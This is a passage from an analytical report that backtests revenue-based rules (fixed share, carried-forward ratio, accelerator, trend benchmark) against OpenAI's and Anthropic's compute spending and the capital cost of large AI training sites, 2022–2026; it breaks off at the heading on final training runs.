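| 2024 | $3.7 billion (reported, partly projected) | $5.5 billion (estimated) | $6.8 billion (estimated) | $5 billion (estimated) |
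| 2025 | $13.07 billion (reported, from a leaked audited statement) | $21 billion (estimated) | $17 billion (estimated) | $10 billion (estimated) |
| 2026 | no figure | over $40 billion, August (reported) | $50 billion (planned) | no figure |

We calculated OpenAI's run rates for 2023–2025 by subtracting Anthropic's part from the two companies' combined revenue in a chart by Epoch AI. The $28 million figure for 2022 also comes from Epoch AI and covers a year that included only the first month of ChatGPT.

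OpenAI's booked revenue for 2023 is the least certain revenue figure in either table. Its annualized revenue reached about $2 billion in December. If monthly revenue rose by the same dollar amount each month from almost nothing, OpenAI booked $1.1 billion that year. If it rose by the same percentage each month from the 2022 average, the total was $0.55 billion, because most of the money came in late in the year (own calculations). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI passed $1 billion in annualized revenue at some point during 2023, but this doesn't show which estimate is closer. Any forecast of 2024 spending based on 2023 revenue carries this twofold uncertainty.

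For 2024, Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, which were obtained by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost of one year's purchases over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $6.8 billion on compute in total. The total would be $5.8 billion without that adjustment and $7.8 billion with a three-year spread (own calculations). Epoch AI combines "training" and "research" into $5 billion of research and development because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

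The documents also contained projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable but finds them plausible, because revenue of $3.7 billion and serving costs of $1.8 billion imply a margin of about 50%, and a company with heavy losses must have spent much more than its revenue.

The table's $2 billion figure for 2023 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, and dividing the 2024 figure by three gives $1.9–2.3 billion (own calculation). This estimate is good enough to compare with a revenue share, but not with the trend benchmark, because a 2024 growth rate calculated from this table would only reproduce Epoch AI's average.

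Two sources suggest that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The second source is OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes the statement as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Half of $34 billion is also $17 billion, but the match is partly luck. The payments to Microsoft overstate compute spending because they include a share of OpenAI's revenue, and understate it because OpenAI also rents compute from other companies. Still, total compute spending far outside $14–20 billion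 would be hard to reconcile with both sources.

The research figure for 2025 assumes that OpenAI's serving cost per dollar of revenue stayed at its 2024 level, about 49 cents. On that assumption, OpenAI spent $6.4 billion on serving, which leaves roughly $10 billion for research (own calculation). If its serving cost per dollar of revenue instead fell as much as Anthropic's did, the research share would be higher.

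OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is a plan, so a backtest for that year has no actual result for OpenAI and only nine months of actual results for Anthropic. Epoch AI (2026) describes the $50 billion as a commitment, which makes it firmer than a budget, since OpenAI has presumably signed contracts for much of it. But if suppliers deliver late, a developer that pays for capacity as it arrives will spend less than planned. Plans can also be too low. Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, nearly $3 billion more than it had projected, according to a press report that Zitron quotes.

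### How much the accounting could move a ratio

Anthropic books cloud-platform sales in full, which inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. It records the platforms' share of those sales under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Tom's Hardware's figures show that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well, so partner fees were at most 19 cents. If Anthropic had booked only its own share, its revenue would have been at most 19% lower, and any ratio of spending to revenue at most 1.23 times as high. For the first half of 2025, the ratio would have been at most 1.11 times as high (own calculations).

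The effect could be larger at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through its own products, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue. On $1 billion of such sales, OpenAI booked $200 million, whereas Anthropic's method would have given $1 billion. Microsoft's sales were reportedly smaller than OpenAI's own. If they had been equally large in 2024, booking them in full would have raised OpenAI's revenue from $3.7 billion to $6.2 billion and cut its ratio of spending to revenue by a factor of 1.67 (own calculation). But Microsoft paid for the compute behind those sales, and OpenAI's $1.8 billion serving cost probably excludes it. Adding the revenue without the compute would make the ratio too low. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from sales hosted by Microsoft, so its revenue before and after that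 month isn't strictly comparable either.

A bigger choice is whether spending includes the cost of serving customers. Total compute was 1.4 times research compute at OpenAI in 2024. At Anthropic it was up to 1.9 times in the first half of 2025 and up to 1.5 times a year later (own calculations). These ratios depend on how costs are classified. Anthropic's research and development costs include the compute its staff use when they work with Claude, even when they are not training a model. The cost of serving free users could be treated as a customer cost or as marketing. If the $640 million that Tom's Hardware attributes to free users were counted as research, Anthropic's research compute for early 2026 would rise by 11%. Anthropic says that demand has exceeded its supply of compute, so its serving costs reflect the capacity it assigned to customers rather than the amount they wanted.

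Prices also distort the figures, because a dollar does not always buy the same amount of compute. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* (2026), a newsletter, reports that Anthropic paid SpaceX less than the full rate of $1.25 billion a month for compute in May and June 2026. If those two months were free, the extreme case, paying the full rate would have raised Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year from $8.95 billion to $11.4 billion, a factor of 1.28. If they were half price, the factor would be 1.14 (own calculations). Part of the reduction may reflect chips that were still coming online, in which case the correction should be smaller.

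The third quarter had the opposite problem, because short-term capacity costs Anthropic significantly more per unit than capacity under its long contracts. If it cost 50% more, the quarter's $9.86 billion bought only as much computing as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices (own calculation). Both adjustments matter when converting the spending into operations, but not when testing what Anthropic spent.

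Cloud credits make compute figures hard to compare when one source reports costs and another reports cash payments. Suppose a developer uses $5 billion of compute and pays for $1 billion of it with credits that a cloud company gave it in exchange for shares. Its compute cost is $5 billion, but its cash payments are $4 billion, so the ratio of compute spending to revenue differs by a factor of 1.25 depending on which figure a newspaper printed.

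Prepayments can distort the figures more. More than half of Anthropic's $5.6 billion cash burn in 2024 was a one-off payment for access to data centers, but the accounts record the cost of compute as it becomes available. If none of the payment had been recorded as a cost in 2024, compute spending on a cash basis would have been at least $5.2 billion, more than twice the $2.4 billion in the table (own calculation). The tables use costs where possible because costs track the compute a company had.

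Run rates have the largest effect of all for Anthropic. The year-end run rate exceeded the year's booked revenue by the following factors (own calculation):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8–3.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was 19 times its booked revenue for 2024, but only 7.3 times its run rate at the end of 2024. Annualizing the latest quarter gives a figure close to the monthly run rate. Four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion, compared with a run rate of $71 billion on the last day of the quarter. Mixing the measures within one series is worse than using either throughout. Someone who compared the $1 billion run rate at the end of 2024 with the $4.6 billion booked in 2025 would conclude that Anthropic's revenue had grown less than fivefold, when booked revenue grew twelvefold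 and the run rate ninefold.

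## Running the backtest on company compute budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic spent far more on compute than their previous year's revenue in every year with usable figures. A forecast that set Anthropic's compute spending equal to its previous year's revenue would have been too low by a factor of 59 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and six to eight in 2026. Carrying forward Anthropic's latest ratio of spending to previous-year revenue would have given forecasts two to three times too high, because revenue grew faster than spending.

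We calculated every forecast, underprediction factor and growth rate below from the figures already tabulated for the two companies. Anthropic's spending figures for 2024 and the last quarter of 2026 are estimates, and OpenAI's figure for 2026 is planned spending.

### Anthropic in 2025, step by step

At the start of 2025, someone with access to Anthropic's accounts would have known that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, and that its compute spending rose from $433 million to about $2.4 billion. Anthropic then spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025.

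At s = 1 the fixed-share rule forecasts $386 million, which is less than Anthropic had spent two years earlier. The rule underpredicts by a factor of 7.33 / 0.386 = 19 at s = 1, 38 at s = 0.5, and 95 at s = 0.2.

The carried-forward ratio is 2024 spending divided by 2023 revenue, or 2.4 / 0.041 = 58.5. Multiplying it by 2024 revenue gives a forecast of $22.6 billion. The factor, actual spending divided by the forecast, is 0.32, so the forecast is 3.1 times actual spending.

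Revenue had risen by $345 million, so adding to last year's budget of $2.4 billion, the accelerator's forecast is $2.75 billion at v = 1 and $3.09 billion at v = 2. These forecasts are too low by factors of 2.7 and 2.4. Most of their accuracy comes from last year's budget, because a forecast of no growth in spending would have been too low by a factor of 3.1.

The trend benchmark applies 2024's 5.5-fold growth again, which gives spending of $13.3 billion. That is 1.8 times the actual figure, the smallest error of the four.

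### Anthropic's results for all years

Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the factors are underprediction factors (own calculations).

| Rule | 2024 forecast | Factor | 2025 forecast | Factor | 2026 forecast | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, s = 0.2 | 0.008 | 293 | 0.077 | 95 | 0.92 | 31–40 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.5 | 0.02 | 117 | 0.19 | 38 | 2.3 | 13–16 |
| Fixed share, s = 1 | 0.04 | 59 | 0.39 | 19 | 4.6 | 6.3–7.9 |
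| Carried-forward ratio | no data | – | 22.6 | 0.32 | 87 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Accelerator, v = 1 | 0.47 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Accelerator, v = 2 | 0.52 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 15.7 | 1.8–2.3 |
| Trend benchmark | no data | – | 13.3 | 0.55 | 22.4 | 1.3–1.6 |
| *Actual spending* | *2.4* | | *7.33* | | *29–36* | |

The accelerator's 2024 forecast treats Anthropic's 2022 revenue as zero. No rule can be tested on 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million, because it had almost no sales the year before.

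The estimate for the last quarter of 2026 could change the direction of only one result, the trend benchmark's. Anthropic had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September, more than any fixed-share or accelerator forecast for the whole year. For the carried-forward ratio to be right, Anthropic would have to spend another $68 billion in the last quarter. According to Sacra, the payments it owes on purchase commitments and leases over the full twelve months from October total $69.8 billion.

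Using a year that ends in September avoids the estimate. From October 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic spent $21.8 billion on compute and booked $35.3 billion in revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that twelve-month revenue had risen by about 1,200%, so revenue in the previous twelve months was roughly $2.7 billion. The factor at s = 1 is therefore 8.0, close to the top of the range for the calendar year.

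The estimate for 2024 matters more, particularly for the trend benchmark. That rule squares the latest spending figure, so a 10% error in the figure becomes a 21% error in the forecast. If Anthropic spent more than $2.5 billion in 2024, the benchmark's forecast for 2025 was too high by more than a factor of 2. At $2.9 billion, the top of the range, it was too high by a factor of 2.6. The same correction would have raised the 2026 factor to between 1.5 and 2.0.

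### Why the error changes sign

The fixed share tests the level of spending, while the carried-forward ratio tests whether spending keeps pace with the previous year's revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew far too quickly for its spending to keep up.

| Anthropic | Growth in spending | Growth in revenue, same year | Growth in revenue, year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5-fold | 9.4-fold | no figure |
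| 2025 | 3.1-fold | 11.9-fold | 9.4-fold |
| 2026 | 3.9- to 4.9-fold | 11.6- to 12.2-fold | 11.9-fold |

Spending was 58.5 times the previous year's revenue in 2024 and 19 times in 2025. The ratio fell by a factor of 3.1, so the 2025 forecast, which carried the 2024 ratio forward, was too high by the same factor.

The claim that AI spending "outran" revenue-based rules holds for any rule that set the budget at an ordinary fraction of revenue already earned. But Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute spending every year since 2023, so a rule that assumed equal growth would have forecast too much spending. Spending was highest relative to revenue when Anthropic had barely begun to sell anything.

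In a forecast that runs several years ahead, the growth error can become the larger one. If a forecaster had measured the ratio of 58.5 in early 2025 and never updated it, applying it to Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue would have given a 2026 forecast of $268 billion, seven to nine times too high. The crude assumption that Anthropic spends all of last year's revenue would have given a forecast six to eight times too low. By 2026, calibrating the rule to real data would have turned an underestimate into an overestimate without making the forecast more accurate.

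The level error can also be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, a budget equal to the previous year's revenue lagged actual spending by 2.9 years in 2024, 2.1 years in 2025 and 1.3–1.5 years in 2026.

Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier and compute costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times's report on the filing. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose 47% and compute spending rose 78%. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that the SpaceX discounts had run out, and Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to short-term capacity, so higher prices explain part of it. One quarter is too little to establish a reversal, but it shows that compute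 spending does not always fall as a share of revenue.

The ratio of each quarter's compute spending to revenue in the same quarter a year earlier shows the same slowdown. It was about 9 in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.1 in both the second and third.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Its 2023 revenue is known only to within a factor of two, so some results are ranges. Its 2023 compute spending of about $2 billion is an extrapolation, so the trend benchmark can't be used for 2025, and the carried-forward and accelerator results for 2024 are rough. The results are our own calculations, in billions of dollars.

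| Rule | 2024 forecast | Factor | 2025 forecast | Factor | 2026 forecast | Factor, against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, s = 0.2 | 0.11–0.22 | 31–62 | 0.74 | 23 | 2.6 | 19 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.5 | 0.28–0.55 | 12–25 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Fixed share, s = 1 | 0.55–1.1 | 6.2–12 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Carried-forward ratio | 39–79 | 0.09–0.17 | 23–46 | 0.37–0.74 | 60 | 0.83 |
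| Accelerator, v = 1 | 2.5–3.1 | 2.2–2.7 | 9.4–10 | 1.7–1.8 | 26 | 1.9 |
| Accelerator, v = 2 | 3.0–4.1 | 1.6–2.2 | 12–13 | 1.3–1.4 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Trend benchmark | no data | – | omitted | – | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| *Actual or planned spending* | *6.8* | | *17* | | *50* | |

For 2023, the fixed share gives a factor of about 71 at s = 1, based on spending of $2 billion and OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million.

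The errors have the same signs as Anthropic's but are smaller. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 while its compute spending grew about 2.5-fold, a much narrower difference than Anthropic's. For 2026, the carried-forward ratio is only 1.2 times too high, and even that error may come from the inputs. If OpenAI spent $14 billion on compute in 2025 instead of $17 billion, the forecast matches the plan almost exactly; if it spent $20 billion, the forecast is 1.4 times too high. These figures therefore don't establish that a proportional rule overpredicts OpenAI's spending in 2026.

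The trend benchmark does about as well as the carried-forward ratio that year. The benchmark forecasts that spending will grow 2.5-fold, as it did in 2025, while the ratio forecasts 3.5-fold growth. OpenAI plans for about threefold growth, which is between the two.

All the rules have usable data for three company-years: Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI in 2026. A rule's typical miss is the geometric mean of its three factors, with any factor below 1 replaced by its reciprocal. It is 1.4–1.5 for the trend benchmark, 1.8–2.0 for the accelerator at v = 2, 2.1–2.2 for the carried-forward ratio, 2.3–2.5 for the accelerator at v = 1 and 7.7–8.3 for the fixed share at s = 1. These are ranges because Anthropic's 2026 is unfinished. Three observations are too few to rank the middle rules. For Anthropic alone, the carried-forward ratio does worse than the accelerator at v = 1 if 2026 spending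 is $29 billion, but better if it is $36 billion.

The accelerator might fit better with another value of *v*. To match OpenAI's spending exactly, it would have needed a *v* of 3.2–3.9 in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026. Using the *v* calculated from OpenAI's 2025 figures would have given a forecast within 8% of its 2026 plan. For Anthropic, the required value was 14 in 2025 and 5–7 in 2026, so the same method would have given a forecast roughly twice too high. One success and one failure give little support for a constant accelerator.

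### Run rates in place of booked revenue

The next table replaces each year's booked revenue with the run rate around the year's end (own calculations). The trend benchmark is unchanged.

| Rule | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI 2026, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, s = 1 | 28 | 7.3 | 3.2–4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Carried-forward ratio | – | 0.27 | 0.43–0.55 | – | 0.91 | 0.77 |
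| Accelerator, v = 1 | – | 2.2 | 1.9–2.4 | – | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Accelerator, v = 2 | – | 1.7 | 1.2–1.6 | – | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Trend benchmark | – | 0.55 | 1.3–1.6 | – | – | 1.2 |

Using run rates cuts the fixed-share error by a third to a half at OpenAI's later revenue levels and by more than half at Anthropic in 2025, but every error factor stays above 2. A forecast that uses s = 0.5 with run rates is still too low by a factor of about five for OpenAI in 2026.

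The accelerator at v = 2 now does slightly better than the trend benchmark in all three comparable company-years, and it is the only revenue-tied rule that does. With twelve variants tested (three fixed shares, two accelerators and the carried-forward ratio, each with two measures of revenue), one could easily win by luck. Its margins are also only 4–13%, while several of the inputs could be wrong by 20%. However, the value v = 2 came from a textbook illustration rather than from these data, so it would be fair to test the rule again on 2027 data.

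### Research compute only

The earlier tests include compute that serves paying customers, which revenue rules were arguably not meant to forecast. Research compute is a fairer target, especially for s = 0.2, since that share comes from corporate research budgets. The table's estimate of Anthropic's research compute in 2026 is $19–24 billion (own calculations), based on the assumption that research keeps the 66% share of compute that Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year.

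| Rule | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, s = 0.2 | 195 | 53–60 | 21–26 | 23–45 | 14 |
| Fixed share, s = 1 | 39 | 11–12 | 4.1–5.2 | 4.5–9.1 | 2.7 |
| Carried-forward ratio | – | 0.27–0.31 | 0.35–0.49 | – | 0.30–0.60 |
| Accelerator, v = 1 | 4.1 | 2.1–2.4 | 2.2–2.9 | – | 1.2–1.3 |
| Trend benchmark | – | 0.56–0.63 | 1.4–2.3 | – | – |

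The fixed share is still too low everywhere. If OpenAI had budgeted for research compute like a large drug company, it would have spent $740 million on it in 2025, compared with an estimated $10 billion in actual spending. The trend benchmark loses some of its advantage because the estimates of research compute for 2024 and 2025 are imprecise and the formula magnifies their errors. At the unfavourable end of its 2026 range, the benchmark is no better than the accelerator.

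The 66% is a minimum, and a larger research share in 2026 would raise the fixed-share factors further.

### Both companies together

Pooling the two companies removes the effect of customers moving from one to the other. It also mixes two ways of booking cloud sales, and OpenAI's larger budget dominates the totals. The companies together spent about $9.2 billion on compute in 2024 and $24.3 billion in 2025, and will likely spend $79–86 billion in 2026 if OpenAI keeps to its plan.

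At s = 1 with booked revenue, the pooled factor is 8–16 in 2024, 6.0 in 2025 and 4.5–4.9 in 2026. The carried-forward ratio overpredicts by a factor of 1.4–2.6 in 2025 and 1.2–1.3 in 2026. The trend benchmark underpredicts by the same factor of 1.2–1.3 in 2026. The accelerator with v = 1 underpredicts by a factor of about two in both 2025 and 2026.

Epoch AI puts the companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. With those figures, the pooled factor at s = 1 falls from 4.4 to 3.7 and then to 2.6–2.9.

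### Which findings hold up

The most robust finding is that the fixed-share rule underpredicts compute spending. With s = 1, the forecast is too low for both companies in every year, with either measure of revenue and either measure of spending. The ratio of actual spending to the forecast is smallest for OpenAI in 2025 with the two measures that favor the rule. Its research compute that year was 1.8 times its run rate at the end of 2024. Bringing that ratio below 1 would also require assuming that OpenAI's compute spending was at the bottom of its plausible range and crediting it with all of Microsoft's sales of its models, generously assumed to equal OpenAI's own sales. Those assumptions would eliminate the underprediction for one company-year at s = 1, but at s = 0.2 spending would still be about 4 times the forecast.

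With a two-year lag, Anthropic's 2026 factor at s = 1 would be 74–94 and OpenAI's would be 14.

The carried-forward ratio overpredicts Anthropic's spending by a factor of about two to four on every measure. For OpenAI, the overprediction in 2024 looks real despite the poor data, because the forecast would still be about three times too high if spending in 2023 were half the assumed $2 billion. For 2025 and 2026, the error on some measures is small enough to be explained by uncertainty in the inputs. The evidence that revenue grew faster than spending is therefore strong for Anthropic but weaker for OpenAI.

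The accelerator with v = 1 forecasts too little spending in every test, but it misses by less than the fixed share with s = 1 does. The trend benchmark's lead over the other revenue rules is the least secure of these results. It holds for total compute spending with booked revenue, but disappears or becomes doubtful when the test uses run rates instead of booked revenue, or research compute instead of total compute.

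### Is a start-up with almost no revenue a fair test?

The factor of 59 partly reflects how little Anthropic sold in 2023. Any rule that multiplies revenue will fail for a company that has none. If the backtest averaged all years together, the earliest years would dominate the result and make the rule look less accurate than it is for a company with substantial revenue.

Sorting the company-years by revenue separates the two cases (own calculations, s = 1, booked revenue and total compute spending).

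| Previous year's revenue | Company and year tested | Underprediction factor |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | OpenAI, 2023 | 71 (rough) |
| $41 million | Anthropic, 2024 | 59 |
| $386 million | Anthropic, 2025 | 19 |
| $0.55–1.1 billion | OpenAI, 2024 | 6.2–12 |
| $3.7 billion | OpenAI, 2025 | 4.6 |
| $4.6 billion | Anthropic, 2026 | 6.3–7.9 |
| $13.1 billion | OpenAI, 2026 | 3.8 (plan) |

The objection is right about the size of the error. Most of the error disappears as revenue grows, so the factor of 59 isn't typical of a revenue rule. But the rule is still too low for companies with more than $3 billion in revenue, which is more than many listed companies have. For these companies, it is about four to eight times too low at s = 1 and 19 to 40 times too low at s = 0.2.

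For both companies, the factor fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the previous year's revenue, so a hundredfold increase in revenue cut it about tenfold. Anthropic's previous-year revenue rose 112-fold between the 2024 and 2026 tests, and its factor fell seven- to ninefold. OpenAI's revenue rose 467-fold between the 2023 and 2026 tests, and its factor fell 19-fold. If this pattern continued, spending would equal the previous year's revenue once a company's annual revenue reached roughly $180–290 billion. Seven data points from two companies are weak evidence for this extrapolation. Revenue is also the denominator of the factor, so some decline is likely whenever revenue grows quickly.

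Anthropic in 2026 and OpenAI in 2025 started from similar revenue, but Anthropic spent a larger multiple of it on compute, so size isn't the whole explanation either. Anthropic's revenue had just grown twelvefold, while OpenAI's had grown three- to sevenfold.

Anthropic's contracts give an early indication of spending at a still larger company. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is 2.0 times the $35.3 billion it booked in the preceding twelve months. Financial Express reports that substantially all of the company's commitments are for compute and infrastructure. Short-term capacity could push actual spending above $69.8 billion.

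In dollars, the rules' forecasts differ more for calendar 2027 than before. Based on the 2026 estimates, the fixed share at s = 1 forecasts $53–56 billion of compute spending at Anthropic, and the accelerator forecasts $77–88 billion with v = 1 and $126–139 billion with v = 2. The trend benchmark gives $112–179 billion. The carried-forward ratio, which assumes revenue rises twelvefold again, gives $331–443 billion, about five to six times what Anthropic has to pay under contract in the year to September.

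## Testing the rules on training clusters and final training runs

A forecast that sets spending equal to the previous year's revenue is too low for the largest training clusters, as it was for company compute budgets, but too high for OpenAI's final training runs. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, cost 2.4 times the company's previous-year revenue to build, while all of OpenAI's final runs in 2025 together probably cost between a quarter and three fifths of that revenue (own calculations).

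Developers publish neither kind of figure, so both series consist of outside estimates.

### What the largest sites cost

Most of the site costs are Epoch AI estimates based on power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count cooling units on satellite images, compare the result with permits and company statements, and estimate how much power the computers can draw. For every site, they multiply that power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical works. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cost estimates are less certain because prices also vary.

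An estimate made by another method is close to Epoch AI's once construction is excluded. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the chips and other hardware at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, at $7 billion in March 2025, leaving out construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives $10.5 billion for the same 200,000 chips. At Epoch AI's rates for a 278-megawatt site, $7.2 billion of that is for computing and $3.3 billion is for construction (own calculation). For September 2024, when Colossus had 100,000 H100 chips, Epoch AI's estimate is $5.3 billion, a little above Nesov's $4–5 billion for a system of that size.

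| Site and date | Capital cost | Owner of the chips | Developers using it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster, 2022 | $0.8 billion, hardware only | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | $5.3 billion | xAI | xAI |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | $10.5 billion | xAI | xAI |
| Abilene, December 2025 | $7.8 billion | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, December 2025 | about $23 billion (own calculation) | Amazon | Anthropic |
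| New Carlisle, October 2026 | $39.3 billion | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene, November 2026 | $31.2 billion | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about $47 billion (own calculation) | xAI | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of GPT-4's hardware. The Abilene figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the latest figure for New Carlisle, Indiana, comes from its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The earlier New Carlisle figure is the latest cost scaled down by computing capacity, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips in December 2025 and 818,000 now. Of these sites, New Carlisle could have the most overstated figures, because it uses chips Amazon designs itself and the uniform rate doesn't account for Amazon not paying Nvidia's profit margin.

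Which site was the largest in late 2026 depends on the date of the estimate. In June, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put xAI's second Memphis site at 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle above it. Epoch AI later raised its figure for the Memphis site to 1,246 megawatts, which gives the $47 billion in the table.

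### Cluster cost compared with the developer's revenue

The first column of the next table shows the cost of each developer's site divided by the developer's booked revenue in the previous year. The second column counts only one year of the cost, spread evenly over five years, so its values are a fifth of those in the first (own calculations).

| Developer, year and site | Full capital cost / previous year's revenue | One year's share of the cost / previous year's revenue |
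|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, a site with 100,000 H100s | 3.6–9.6 | 0.7–1.9 |
| OpenAI, 2025, Abilene | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI, 2026, Abilene | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic, 2025, New Carlisle | 58 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2026, New Carlisle | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Each ratio is the factor by which the forecast is too low at s = 1. For smaller shares, the factor is the ratio divided by s. Measured against capital cost, every fixed-share forecast is therefore too low. At s = 0.2, the forecast is too low by a factor of 12 for Abilene in 2026 and 43 for New Carlisle.

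With the cost spread over five years, the fixed share at s = 0.5 fits OpenAI closely, with factors of 0.84 in 2025 and 0.95 in 2026. But this calculation charges a full year's cost for OpenAI's Abilene site at its December or November size, and half of the site opened only in September and November 2026. Weighting each stage by its days in service gives an average of $16.3 billion of equipment and a yearly cost of $3.3 billion, or 0.25 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. For one site in one year, the forecast at s = 0.5 is therefore nearly five times too low, about right or twice too high, depending only on the accounting method (own calculations).

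None of these is the rent OpenAI pays Oracle, which also has to cover electricity, interest and Oracle's profit. According to Epoch AI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the site with the most computing capacity at some point since August 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever owned the largest site, so a ratio of cluster cost to developer revenue usually compares one company's purchase with another company's sales.

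The 2024 row for OpenAI is the weakest because Epoch AI's records show no OpenAI site of that size until March 2025. The company may have combined several sites or used one that Epoch AI doesn't track. The 2025 figure would be higher if it were based on Microsoft's Atlanta data center, which OpenAI also uses, instead of Abilene. The Atlanta site had more computing capacity that year and had cost about $12 billion, or 3.1 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue (own calculation).

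Sites also open in blocks, so the yearly figures move in jumps. Abilene's ratio was 1.8 on 31 October 2026 and 2.4 the next day, because Epoch AI assumes that the last two of its eight buildings opened on 1 November, though Oracle has confirmed delivery of only six.

The other revenue rules do about as well on clusters as on total compute. Carrying OpenAI's 2025 ratio forward gives $28 billion for 2026, which is too low by a factor of 1.1. The same method gives about $270 billion for Anthropic, which is seven times too high. The accelerator's forecasts are too low by factors of 1.8 for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic at v = 1, and by 1.2 and 1.3 at v = 2 (own calculations). Carrying a ratio forward from 2022 fails badly. GPT-4's hardware cost 29 times OpenAI's revenue that year, and applying that multiple to 2025 revenue gives $373 billion for 2026, 17 times the estimated cost of Abilene's hardware.

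A forecaster who ignored revenue and extended the trend in hardware costs would have predicted the hardware cost of the largest site well. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. Extending that trend from Colossus's $7 billion gives $21.5 billion by the end of November 2026. Hardware at the largest site had cost $27–32 billion by then, depending on whether New Carlisle or Colossus 2 counts as the largest, so the trend was too low by a factor of 1.3–1.5 (own calculations).

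### xAI: a cluster before the revenue

xAI, founded in 2023, began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in April 2024 and had 100,000 chips running there by 2 September. Its 2023 sales must have been close to zero, since it released its first chatbot, Grok, only that November. No fixed share of those sales comes near $5.3 billion, and dividing by them gives no meaningful ratio to carry forward.

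xAI had $22 billion of equipment at its two Memphis sites by the end of 2025 and almost $49 billion by June 2026 (own calculations from Epoch AI's figures). Even excluding Colossus 2, it would have needed more than $5 billion of revenue in the year it was founded to satisfy the rule at s = 1. No reliable series of xAI's AI revenue is available for the later years, and the merger with SpaceX makes one harder to construct because the combined company also earns revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet.

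xAI is one company with an unusually rich founder, so it says little about how often this happens. It does rule out the strong claim that a developer has to earn revenue before it can build at the frontier.

Colossus 1 eventually brought in money from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use the whole site. It had by then cost $12.9 billion, or 2.8 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue (own calculation), a typical ratio for this section. A backtest can go wrong if it assigns clusters to their current users. Epoch AI's table of record sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every date, including September 2024, when xAI was training its own models there. Taken literally, the column implies that Anthropic had a cluster worth 129 times its previous year's revenue twenty months before it signed the contract.

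### What a final run costs

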